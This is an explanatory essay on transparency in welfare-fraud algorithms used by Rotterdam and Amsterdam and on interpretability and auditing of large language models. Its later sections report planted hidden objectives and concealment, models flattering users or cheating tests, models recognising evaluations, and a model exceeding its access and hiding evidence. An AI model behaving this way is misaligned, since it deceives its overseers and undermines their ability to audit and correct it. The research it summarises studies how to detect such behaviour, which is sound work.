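They gave two examples of what a letter might tell a woman the city had selected. With Rotterdam's method, the city would have to write that a certain number of trees had selected her because of her age, and a certain number because of her living arrangements. Even this would be too simple, because the method adds up the trees' outputs instead of counting them as votes. With a simpler method, the city could write that it had selected her because she was between two stated ages and had a particular living arrangement. She could then point out that she no longer lived with anyone, or argue that the city should not use her age.

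The committee also judged whether a city should use each of 17 inputs. It accepted missed appointments and age. It rejected others, including gender, postcode, low literacy, visits to a psychologist and assertiveness. The committee needed only a list of inputs to make these judgments, not the trained model. That list is the part of Rotterdam's disclosure that a layperson could most easily have used.

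Kersing (2026), a doctoral thesis, quotes Ceylan, a critic of the Dutch welfare system who wants citizens to have full access to what the city holds on them, including "files, notifications, notes, everything". In Rotterdam, a welfare recipient with such access could have read her caseworker's comment that she seemed dispirited and objected to it. She would also have needed a description of the model's inputs to learn that the mere existence of a comment could change her score. The caseworkers may not have known this either, since their manual did not mention that their notes went into the model.

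### Amsterdam's fifteen curves

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019. It scored new welfare applications to help decide which ones investigators should examine more closely. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find a larger share of faulty applications and treat groups more fairly than its caseworkers did. MIT Technology Review investigated the project with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, and the Pulitzer Center republished its account as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

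Smart Check had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of generalized additive model like the one the data scientists in the previous section examined.

An explainable boosting machine also learns by adding small trees that correct earlier errors, but each tree uses only one input. The training program goes through the inputs in turn, many times over, and adds a small correction for each. At the end it combines all the trees for an input, such as the number of addresses, into a single curve. The curve gives the points that an applicant receives for each possible value of that input. A person's total is the sum of her points from all the curves plus a fixed starting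 amount:

total = starting amount + points for addresses + points for assets + …

The model then converts the total into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−total). Amsterdam flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

Suppose a model of this kind has three inputs, with invented values:

| Part of the calculation | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting amount | −0.2 |
| Three addresses on file | +0.5 |
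| Assets of €4,000 | −0.1 |
| Received benefits last year | +0.3 |
| Total | 0.5 |

A total of 0.5 gives a score of 0.62, so the city would investigate. If one of the three addresses is a mistake and the curve gives only 0.1 points for two, correcting the mistake lowers the total to 0.1 and the score to 0.52, which is below the threshold. Going from three addresses to two lowers anyone's total by 0.4 points, regardless of their other inputs. In Rotterdam's model, the effect could depend on any of the other inputs. Designers of an explainable boosting machine can also let some pairs of inputs interact, but each pair needs a two-dimensional chart, which is harder to read than a curve.

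With Smart Check, a city could therefore give an applicant the kind of explanation the Algorithm Audit committee wanted. It would still have to decide how much of the information in the model's 15 curves to include in a letter. In the apartment experiments, people were worst at predicting a model's output when they could see all eight of its weights.

### Bias that no curve could show

When Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for its code and documents in 2023, the city sent them immediately, along with several versions of its Smart Check model. But the model's curves for individual inputs could not show whether it was fair to people of different nationalities, because none of them covered nationality. Migrants might have more addresses than other applicants, for example, and only data on real applicants would reveal the effect.

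European privacy law prevented the city from handing over those data, so the reporters wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real records and sent back totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* acknowledges that this required some trust, since the city could have altered the figures. The reporters saw no sign that it had, though the city could not exactly reproduce all of its own earlier results.

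The first version of the model produced these results when the city tried it on past applications:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The figures give both groups grounds for complaint, since non-Dutch applicants were more likely to face a needless investigation, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. They imply that the city's experts judged about 60% of non-Dutch applications and 47% of Dutch ones to need investigation. When these rates differ between groups, an imperfect model generally cannot treat the groups equally on every measure. Amsterdam chose to equalize the second row, the share of all applicants in each group whom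 it wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. Studying the model more closely would not have settled which measure to equalize.

To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among the cases that had needed investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the cases that had not, it did the reverse. In tests on past applications, this made the shares of wrongly flagged people almost equal in the two groups. But it widened the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked.

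The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications in 2023. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Both biases were the reverse of those in the first version. The model also led to more investigations, although it was supposed to reduce them. One likely cause is that over half of the past cases in the training data had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare applicants. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags. Lighthouse could not explain why the bias had changed direction, though chance may have played some part because there were so few applications.

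Accounts of the pilot's results differ. The city reports on openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse found that the model was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigation. Neither account can be conclusive because, according to Lighthouse, the model replaced the caseworkers' initial screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications. In November 2023 the responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project because the city could not be certain that it would prevent discrimination.

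In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts, who researches algorithmic fairness, says that "you can only really determine discrimination once it has already occurred." Amsterdam's experience supports this. The city had a readable model, a careful audit and approval from outside consultants, but it found the problem only after running the model on live applications.

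The audit also found bias in the caseworkers' decisions, which no one had measured before. The caseworkers had been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants, and the city went back to relying on them. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, found the city's decision hard to accept, since many objections to the model applied to the caseworkers too. Controlled tests are easier to run on a model than on a caseworker, because the model can score the same application again with one fact changed.

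### The residents' council

Before the pilot, Amsterdam had sought advice from its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. In late 2021 city staff presented the model's purpose, data and bias analysis to the members and answered their questions. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop.

The members objected to inputs such as year of birth, which they considered discriminatory. They also thought it disproportionate to process so much personal data when, by their figure, only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. They worried that the city was using algorithms on its residents without enough openness or democratic control.

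Only the objection to year of birth depended on a technical detail, and the council members needed only the list of inputs to raise it. It was also the easiest for the city to act on, and the designers removed age and reduced the number of inputs. The council could not have judged from the shape of a curve whether a 3% fraud rate justified the intrusion. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, recalled, "we wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" The city could not have answered that until it had tried the model on real people.

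Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, argued on technical grounds that correcting the model for nationality would not guarantee fairness to smaller groups, such as migrant women, and that biases against them would be hard to detect. The results for parents gave his argument some support, since a correction for one group had made things worse for another. He also thought it wrong to judge citizens by such predictions at all, so a better correction would not have satisfied him.

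The Participation Council advised against the project 20 months before the city stopped it. This does not mean it had foreseen the pilot's results, since most of its reasons would have applied to an unbiased model too, and Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported the idea. Its members still understood enough to give useful advice, but they had no power to decide. Elected city councillors heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. The city abolished the Participation Council in 2024 (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024).

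*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) criticises transparency in public services for producing technical material that people find hard to understand and cannot act on. In Amsterdam, the inability to act was the more serious problem, because better explanations of the model would not have given the Participation Council a vote.

### Whether other agencies could do the same

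Amsterdam's Smart Check shows that a deployed system can be made technically transparent. The city gave outsiders the code, the documents and several versions of the model, and let them test the model on data it could not legally share. Rotterdam eventually released its trained model too, though the model was hard to understand. But both cities controlled their systems by then. Amsterdam had built Smart Check itself, and Rotterdam had taken over development from Accenture in 2018.

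Agencies that buy their software often refuse to release information about it. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) describes MiDAS, a system that Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud. It wrongly denied benefits to tens of thousands of people and was wrong in 93% of cases. Ten years after its launch, a lawyer for some of those people still did not know whether he had seen the actual algorithm. A privacy group asked other US agencies for tests of a fraud model they had bought, and some refused because the results were proprietary or confidential. The agencies and their suppliers could end this secrecy.

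Whether technical transparency is feasible for most systems also depends on how many of them are simple. The Dutch government runs a public Algorithm Register where public bodies describe the algorithms they use, and many of the entries are for ordinary calculations. One municipality checks whether people have filled in the required fields of a form. Others compare a person's benefits with their other income to check for overpayment. A programmer could explain most such rules in a few minutes. But the register also includes software that finds and blacks out personal data in documents, which often requires machine learning.

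These examples do not show what share of the registered systems are simple. The register categorizes systems by impact or legal status, not complexity. For example, one entry in the "High-Risk AI-system" category describes a set of calculation rules for deciding which benefit standard applies to a resident. To count the simple systems, somebody would have to read each system's technical description, and even that might not be enough.

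Smart Check appears in Amsterdam's Algorithm Register under the title *Researchworthiness*. Under "technical design", the city lists the model's expected advantages but doesn't mention that it is an explainable boosting machine, so a reader could not tell that it was interpretable. The entry gives the model's status as "out of use", but in September 2025 it still contained claims from before the pilot that the model treated groups more equally and chose cases better than staff did, so someone who relied on the entry would have been less well informed than a newspaper reader.

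### Rudin's case for simple models

Agencies may not need a model as complicated as Rotterdam's to make accurate predictions from tabular data, meaning records in rows and columns. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Rudin (2018) finds that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones when the columns are already meaningful, such as age or number of previous arrests.

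Her main example is COMPAS, the commercial risk score that US courts use. It seems to be a black box only because its owner keeps it secret. Experts designed it from surveys, and its documentation suggests that people could understand the formula if the company published it.

Rudin compares it with a rule list that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of these is true:

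- The person is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences.
- The person has more than three previous offences.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. CORELS finds the list with the lowest value of (share of errors) + λ × (number of rules), where λ is the penalty for each rule. With λ set to 0.005, an extra rule must reduce the share of errors by at least half a percentage point to be included. Mathematical shortcuts let the program rule out most candidate lists without testing them, so it can prove that no other list has a lower value.

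*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports that rule lists learned in this way were right about 66.5% of the time on people left out of the training data. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time. The difference is well within the variation between test groups, so neither was clearly more accurate. The comparison slightly favoured the rule lists, which had learned from people in the same county. It also reduced COMPAS's ten-point scale to a yes or no. Even so, a secret formula with more than 130 inputs should have clearly outperformed three rules.

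Short rules also leave less room for data-entry errors. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. A judge can also see at once that the rules ignore the seriousness of the current charge. Rudin notes that COMPAS ignores it too, and suspects that many judges don't know this.

A 19-year-old male defendant with no criminal record could read the list and see that it predicts his arrest from his age and sex alone, and his lawyer could challenge that. But a readable list can still be unfair. Like COMPAS, this one wrongly predicted arrest much more often for Black people than for white people, although race was not one of its inputs. As in Amsterdam, finding this required data on real people.

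Rudin objects to the usual alternative of keeping the complex model and adding a separate explanation. She argues that if the explanation always matched the model, the agency could use the explanation instead. If it matches in only 90% of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the person who receives it cannot tell. An explanation can even predict a model's output well while relying on different factors from the model. The news organization ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race, but COMPAS might not use race itself, only facts correlated with it.

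She suggests banning black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how well interpretable models do on the same task. Rotterdam's model was so inaccurate that a much simpler one might well have matched it. Amsterdam's disappointing pilot is weak evidence against her proposal, because a more complex model would have learned from the same unrepresentative cases.

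The accuracy gap between simple and complex models varies by task. Simple models most easily match complex ones where nothing predicts very well, as with future arrests. Where many inputs interact, a complex model may be clearly better, and an agency has to build both to find out. Rudin admits that good interpretable models can take more expertise and computing time, though she thinks the extra effort is justified when a mistake could keep someone in prison. Her milder proposal would at least make the size of the gap public.

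A model that counts as interpretable can also confuse its readers. Three rules fit in a short letter, but understanding 15 curves means reading charts, and Rotterdam's 315 inputs would have produced 315 curves. The data scientists in the previous section only had to read separate curves or charts of inputs' importance, and they missed more than half of the planted faults. Rudin herself regards interpretability as a matter of degree that depends on the field.

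Her argument is weakest for images and language. She accepts that complex networks have a large advantage with images, though she thinks designers can make some of them more interpretable without losing accuracy. A variable like "number of previous offences" has a meaning before any model uses it, but a single pixel in a photograph doesn't, and a word's meaning depends on the words around it. A curve for each pixel or word would therefore explain very little, and nobody has a short rule list that can hold a conversation. Researchers who want to understand a language model have to look for meaningful quantities among the numbers it computes.

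## What researchers can read inside a large language model

Anyone can download Google's language model Gemma-3-27B and look at all 27 billion of its weights, but they cannot tell from them what the model will write. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about a short piece of code that returns random numbers. In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma gave the wrong range for these numbers, such as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min". When the researchers' AI agent renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. The agent found the cause by editing the question and counting the answers, which requires only black-box access.

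Gemma is an open-weight model, meaning its developer has published the weights. Researchers can run the model on their own computers, record its internal computation and retrain it. But the weights are of little direct use to anyone who wants to know why the model gave a particular answer. Developers have much the same difficulty with their own models. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a summary of research by the AI company Anthropic, states that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

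### Why single numbers mean so little

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each as a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through dozens of layers, each of which uses its weights to compute new numbers. The last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. The numbers computed in between are called activations. They change with every token, while the weights stay the same across texts.

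*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains that a unit in a layer often responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts, so a reader can't simply label each unit with one concept and watch which ones become active. The likely reason is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers call this superposition.

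An invented example with two units and three concepts shows how it can work:

| Concept in the text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbits | 1 | 0 |
| Taxes | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tuesdays | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Unit 1 helps represent all three concepts, so a value of −0.5 there could mean either taxes or Tuesdays. The two units together identify the concept if the text contains only one. If the text mentions both taxes and Tuesdays, their values add up to −1 and 0, the exact opposite of the values for rabbits. The arrangement therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together. In a real model, thousands of units in each layer share far more concepts than this, and nobody has a list of them.

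### Circuit tracing

In March 2025 Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing, which tries to recover the steps by which a model arrives at its next token. The researchers first train a more readable replacement for the parts of the model that contain these units. The replacement consists of "features", which are meant to stand for one concept each. Training minimizes, roughly,

error in reproducing the original parts' output + λ × total activity of the features

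where λ determines how heavily training penalizes activity. The penalty keeps most features silent most of the time. For Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest replacement had 30 million features, but typically only about a hundred are active at any one token.

The features have no names after training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the usual way to name them, in which a person or another model looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and notes what they have in common. Some features still mix concepts. Ameisen and colleagues mention one that activates on the name "Michael Jordan" but more strongly on the word "synergy".

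The replacement is also inaccurate. For a small research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in 50% of tests. This slightly understates its accuracy, because the researchers excluded easy cases, in which the original gave one token a probability above 80%. To study a single prompt, they add corrections that make the replacement's output match the original's exactly. The replacement may still reach that output differently, which was also Rudin's objection to explaining a complex model with a simpler one. The researchers also freeze the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, so the method can show what information moved but not why.

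The researchers then draw an attribution graph, with arrows from the words of the prompt through the active features to the output. The strength of an arrow is the activity of the feature it starts from, multiplied by the weight that connects the two features. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A program removes the least influential parts, which typically cuts the number of features and other nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain. People manually group the features that do the same job, because none of the automatic methods that Ameisen and colleagues tried was good enough.

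The last step is to test the graph on the original model. If the graph indicates that certain features produce the answer, the researchers suppress those features and check whether the answer changes as predicted.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed "calc: 36+59=". They found two main routes to the answer:

- One route estimates the size of the sum. Features for "about 30" and "about 59" feed into features for a sum of roughly 92.
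- The other finds the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 6 and one for numbers ending in 9 together activate a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, and this leads to "the sum ends in 5".

A number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The entries in the addition table are necessary because a unit can only add up its inputs and compare the total with a threshold. Suppose one unit had to detect every pair of numbers that adds up to 5. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But the inputs for those two sums, taken together, are the same as for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the unit would also be active for at least one of these, neither of which equals 5. The nine-number network needed its units A and B for the same reason, since no single unit can detect that exactly one input is on.

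The tests mostly supported the graph. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98. This fits the idea of separate routes, because the tens digit stayed the same and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph identifies the right parts but does not predict exactly what happens when someone interferes with them.

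Anthropic's companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, reports that when Claude was asked how it had got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, and the model's training data presumably included many such explanations. Nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying a 1. The model had learned both to add and to explain addition, but its explanation did not describe its computation. This example does not show whether the reasoning that models write out before they answer is more reliable.

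Addition is a favourable case. The companion paper reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Anthropic also estimated that understanding a graph took a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of only tens of words. In May 2025 the company released software that lets anyone draw such graphs of open-weight models, though reading them still takes an expert. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) states that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps.

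### Turning activations into English

Circuit tracing shows how features influence each other, but people have to interpret the result. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) states that the outputs of such tools "don't speak for themselves". In May 2026 the company introduced a tool that produces ordinary sentences.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One receives the activations at a single token, a list of numbers h, and writes a short text about them. The other receives only this text and produces a reconstruction of the numbers, ĥ. Training minimizes the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstruction can be accurate only if the text carries a lot of information about the activations. The NLAs in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente,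 Kantamneni et al., 2026) scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activations and 1 means perfect reconstruction.

This score does not reward statements for being true or even readable. The researchers got readable text by first training both models on summaries that another Claude model had written. The text still contains many false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA correctly identified the subject but also mentioned a specific source that was not in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more often right than details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

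The texts can be useful when read this way. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the NLA's texts had referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected that the model had learned to guess people's native languages from slight cues. They later found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. An outsider with the same NLA could have suspected the same thing, but would have needed the training data to confirm it.

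Researchers have also used NLAs to find signs that a model recognizes when it is being tested. A model that behaves well only during tests could pass every safety evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to 50 tokens from each of Opus 4.6's transcripts and counted a transcript if any of the 50 resulting texts referred to an evaluation. The share of transcripts counted exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in what it wrote. The share was 4% for ordinary coding sessions. The figures rose and fell as expected when the researchers made the tests more or less realistic or changed the activations directly, so they probably reflect something real. But they are suitable only for comparisons, because checking 100 tokens per transcript instead of 50 would have raised them all.

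In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested NLAs on questions with known answers. They asked the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to infer, for example, when a book was written or what an essay writer's native language was. Under almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better with the NLA's descriptions of Qwen's own activations than with the original document. The activations evidently contained information that Qwen did not use when asked for it. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the document alone than Qwen did with either source, so the NLA's advantage may disappear when the model answering the questions is capable enough.

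The researchers also found that longer training can make an NLA less useful. All of its abilities improved at first, but some, including the ability to name the technique behind an answer to a maths problem, then declined even as the reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones made the texts more accurate when the researchers did it briefly at the end of training, but vague when they did it throughout.

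A layperson can read an NLA's output but would need training to read an attribution graph. However, the reader still has to know which statements in the NLA's output to ignore.

### A model with a hidden objective

The tools are valuable for what they help people find out, so researchers measure their value by planting a secret in a model and asking others to discover it. The best-known case is in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a 2025 paper by Samuel Marks and colleagues.

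Their target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second program that grades its answers. The researchers first trained the target on invented documents about a supposed University of Oxford study, which listed 52 mistaken preferences of reward models. These included a preference for recipes containing chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the target to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it expected reward models to score highly, even when this was bad for the user.

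Four teams of researchers examined the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. This is weaker evidence for white-box access than it appears, because the successful teams used several methods, including searching the training data and trying to provoke the model into revealing the objective. The results therefore don't show how much the weights helped and how much the data did.

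Later experiments with AI agents as auditors suggest that the data mattered more. In 2025 Anthropic gave an agent tools similar to those of the human teams. TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment* reports that the agent found the root cause in 10–13% of its investigations, or 42% when another agent combined the findings of many. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that these agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder, an earlier tool that also splits activations into features, only if the autoencoder's training data had included the invented documents. They suspect that such a tool may be mainly a complicated way to search the data.

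Their own agents could succeed without any training data if they had an NLA. Noqta's *Anthropic Translates Claude's Thoughts Into Plain English With Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that these agents succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read an NLA text that described this as a known bias of reward models. White-box access therefore helped, although at least 85% of the investigations still failed. Agents that could search the documents from the first stage of training did well without an NLA, because a search for "reward model" found the invented study almost immediately.

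### Asking the model or looking inside

A test with only one planted objective is narrow. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It could chat with the target and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

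| Tool in addition to chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Many replies that start with words the auditor has chosen | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

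In the three successful conditions, a second model wrote the prompts. When the auditor had to write them itself, these tools gave it no advantage over chat. The tools count as black-box because they don't examine activations, but they require more control over the input than an ordinary chat window offers.

The worst-performing tool was a white-box one that led the target models to confess to faults they did not have. The other white-box tools' results depended on how the researchers had trained the target. On the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents about it, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models trained more thoroughly against confessing, the same tools scored three to four points lower than chat alone.

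These averages partly reflect the auditor's failings. On one group of models, the auditor uncovered a hidden opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed it to the subject of regulation. In another case, the tool displayed features related to programming competitions, but the auditor didn't infer that the model was cheating on programming tests. A better auditor might get more out of the same information, but it would probably also get more out of the black-box tools, one of which revealed the opposition to regulation in 15 of 16 attempts.

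White-box tools should have the greatest advantage when a model can't or won't explain itself. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested this directly with 720 small models. Each made yes-or-no decisions from ten facts, and its hidden rule depended on between one and four of them. For instance, a model might break a safety policy only if oversight was low, logging was off and the risk was above a certain level. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to cite irrelevant facts, and the rest received no training in explaining. An AI agent saw ten decisions and then predicted others:

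| What the agent had besides ten decisions | No trained explanations | True explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. Otherwise the best method was relevance patching, which estimates how much each fact pushed the decision towards yes or no. It builds on gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an input changed very slightly. A plain gradient method also helped. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not, probably because their results mostly reflected which facts the model had received rather than which it had used. This is fairly strong evidence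 against circuit tracing, because the models were small and the rules simple. An AI research agent then spent about 25 hours trying 78 variations and improved on relevance patching by only one or two percentage points.

All of these behaviours were planted, and planted secrets may be unusually easy to find. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a tool that answers questions about activations. When tested on models that were hiding a secret word, it found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box tool. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such a word can stand out because it appears nowhere in the conversation. In ordinary use, the cause of a behaviour is usually something in the prompt, like the names "max" and "min", and does not stand out in this way.

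They therefore tested the tools on thousands of mistakes and oddities that nobody had planted in the models. An AI agent read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and predicted whether the change would affect the behaviour. Some agents could also use an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three improved the predictions. The result held for two target models and for agents from three companies.

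The NLA's texts almost always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But they stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the cases where the change made a difference. An NLA can thus show that a model is representing parameter names without showing that the names are misleading it.

Karvonen and colleagues also went back to the four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used NLAs or related tools to explain odd behaviour, including the replies in Russian. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour. Nobody has yet clearly shown, then, that an NLA led researchers to an explanation they would otherwise have missed. The tool can still be useful, because evidence for one explanation is more helpful than a list of guesses.

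The test was somewhat unfair to white-box tools, because the agents could read activations but not change them. It also concerned questions that anyone can settle by editing the prompt, for one or two dollars per investigation. White-box tools would be most valuable for questions that can't be settled this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. In those cases, nobody can check whether the tools are right, and their failure on questions with known answers is a reason to trust them less.

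### The dispute over full understanding

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the most prominent optimist. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes his April 2025 statement that people were right to be concerned that developers "do not understand how our own AI creations work". He also set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027.

Anthropic has since made white-box tools part of its pre-release audits. Bazzani and Mossing describe how an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain more access to a computer system than it was supposed to have, then removed the evidence. The NLA's texts described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, NLAs turned up cases in which the model seemed to be reasoning about how it would be graded, although neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned grading.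 These are the sort of problems Amodei had in mind, but reliable detection is still a long way off. NLAs' texts contain too many false claims, and Anthropic's own researchers contributed to the study that found no benefit from them. Reliably detecting most problems would also not mean detecting all of them, since cryptographic theory shows that some planted behaviours can escape even a full inspection of a model.

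In late 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team would instead work on concrete safety problems and measure its progress on tasks that stand in for them. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could detect when it was being tested. In that work, adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations had worked better than more complex methods.

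Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". A probe is a weighted sum of activations that researchers train to detect one thing, such as deception. It has the same form as the invented credit score, but no one could say what its inputs mean. It can flag what it was trained to detect without anyone understanding why. Nanda wants to combine many partial tools like this so that each adds some confidence that a system is safe.

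The experiments of 2026 mostly support him. Simple methods did well, and tools meant to give a fuller account often added nothing. But his approach depends on choosing good stand-in tasks, and the blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* calls the reliance on them "quietly broken". This is a serious worry, because NLAs would seem to work if tested only on the model with the hidden objective, but not if tested only on natural behaviour.

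Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the original aim was misguided. In a 2025 article, he and Laura Hiscott argued that large models are complex systems, like brains or the weather, and that nobody should expect to reduce their behaviour to mechanisms simple enough for a person to understand. They would rather study broad patterns across many units than trace individual circuits.

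Circuit tracing's poor results in *Pando* and its limited success on Anthropic's own prompts fit this view. The addition example counts against the strongest form of the view, because researchers found a mechanism there that a person can follow in a minute. NLAs are harder to classify. The people who developed them want to understand models from the inside, but NLAs describe a whole set of activations at once and don't trace any circuit, so Hendrycks could accept all their successes so far without changing his mind.

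## The reasoning that language models write out

Many language models write out their reasoning, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. It is in ordinary language, so a layperson can read it without the tools that researchers need to study weights and activations. The weights determine the answer, but the written reasoning may not describe what produced that answer.

Claude gave its false account of how it had added 36 and 59 after it had answered, so the account could not have affected the sum. Reasoning written before an answer can affect that answer, because a model uses everything it has written so far as input for the next token.

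### Why models write before they answer

A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out before producing each token. Writing down an intermediate result gets round this limit. A model that can't calculate 17 × 24 × 31 in one go can write that 17 × 24 = 408, and then only has to multiply 408 by 31 to get 12,648.

Developers strengthen this habit through reinforcement learning. They give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions, and let it write at length. They then adjust the weights to make texts that led to correct answers more likely. The reward normally depends on the answer, not on whether the text accurately describes the model's computation. The text is therefore likely to contain the steps the model can't do without, but to be less reliable about anything that can influence the answer without being written down.

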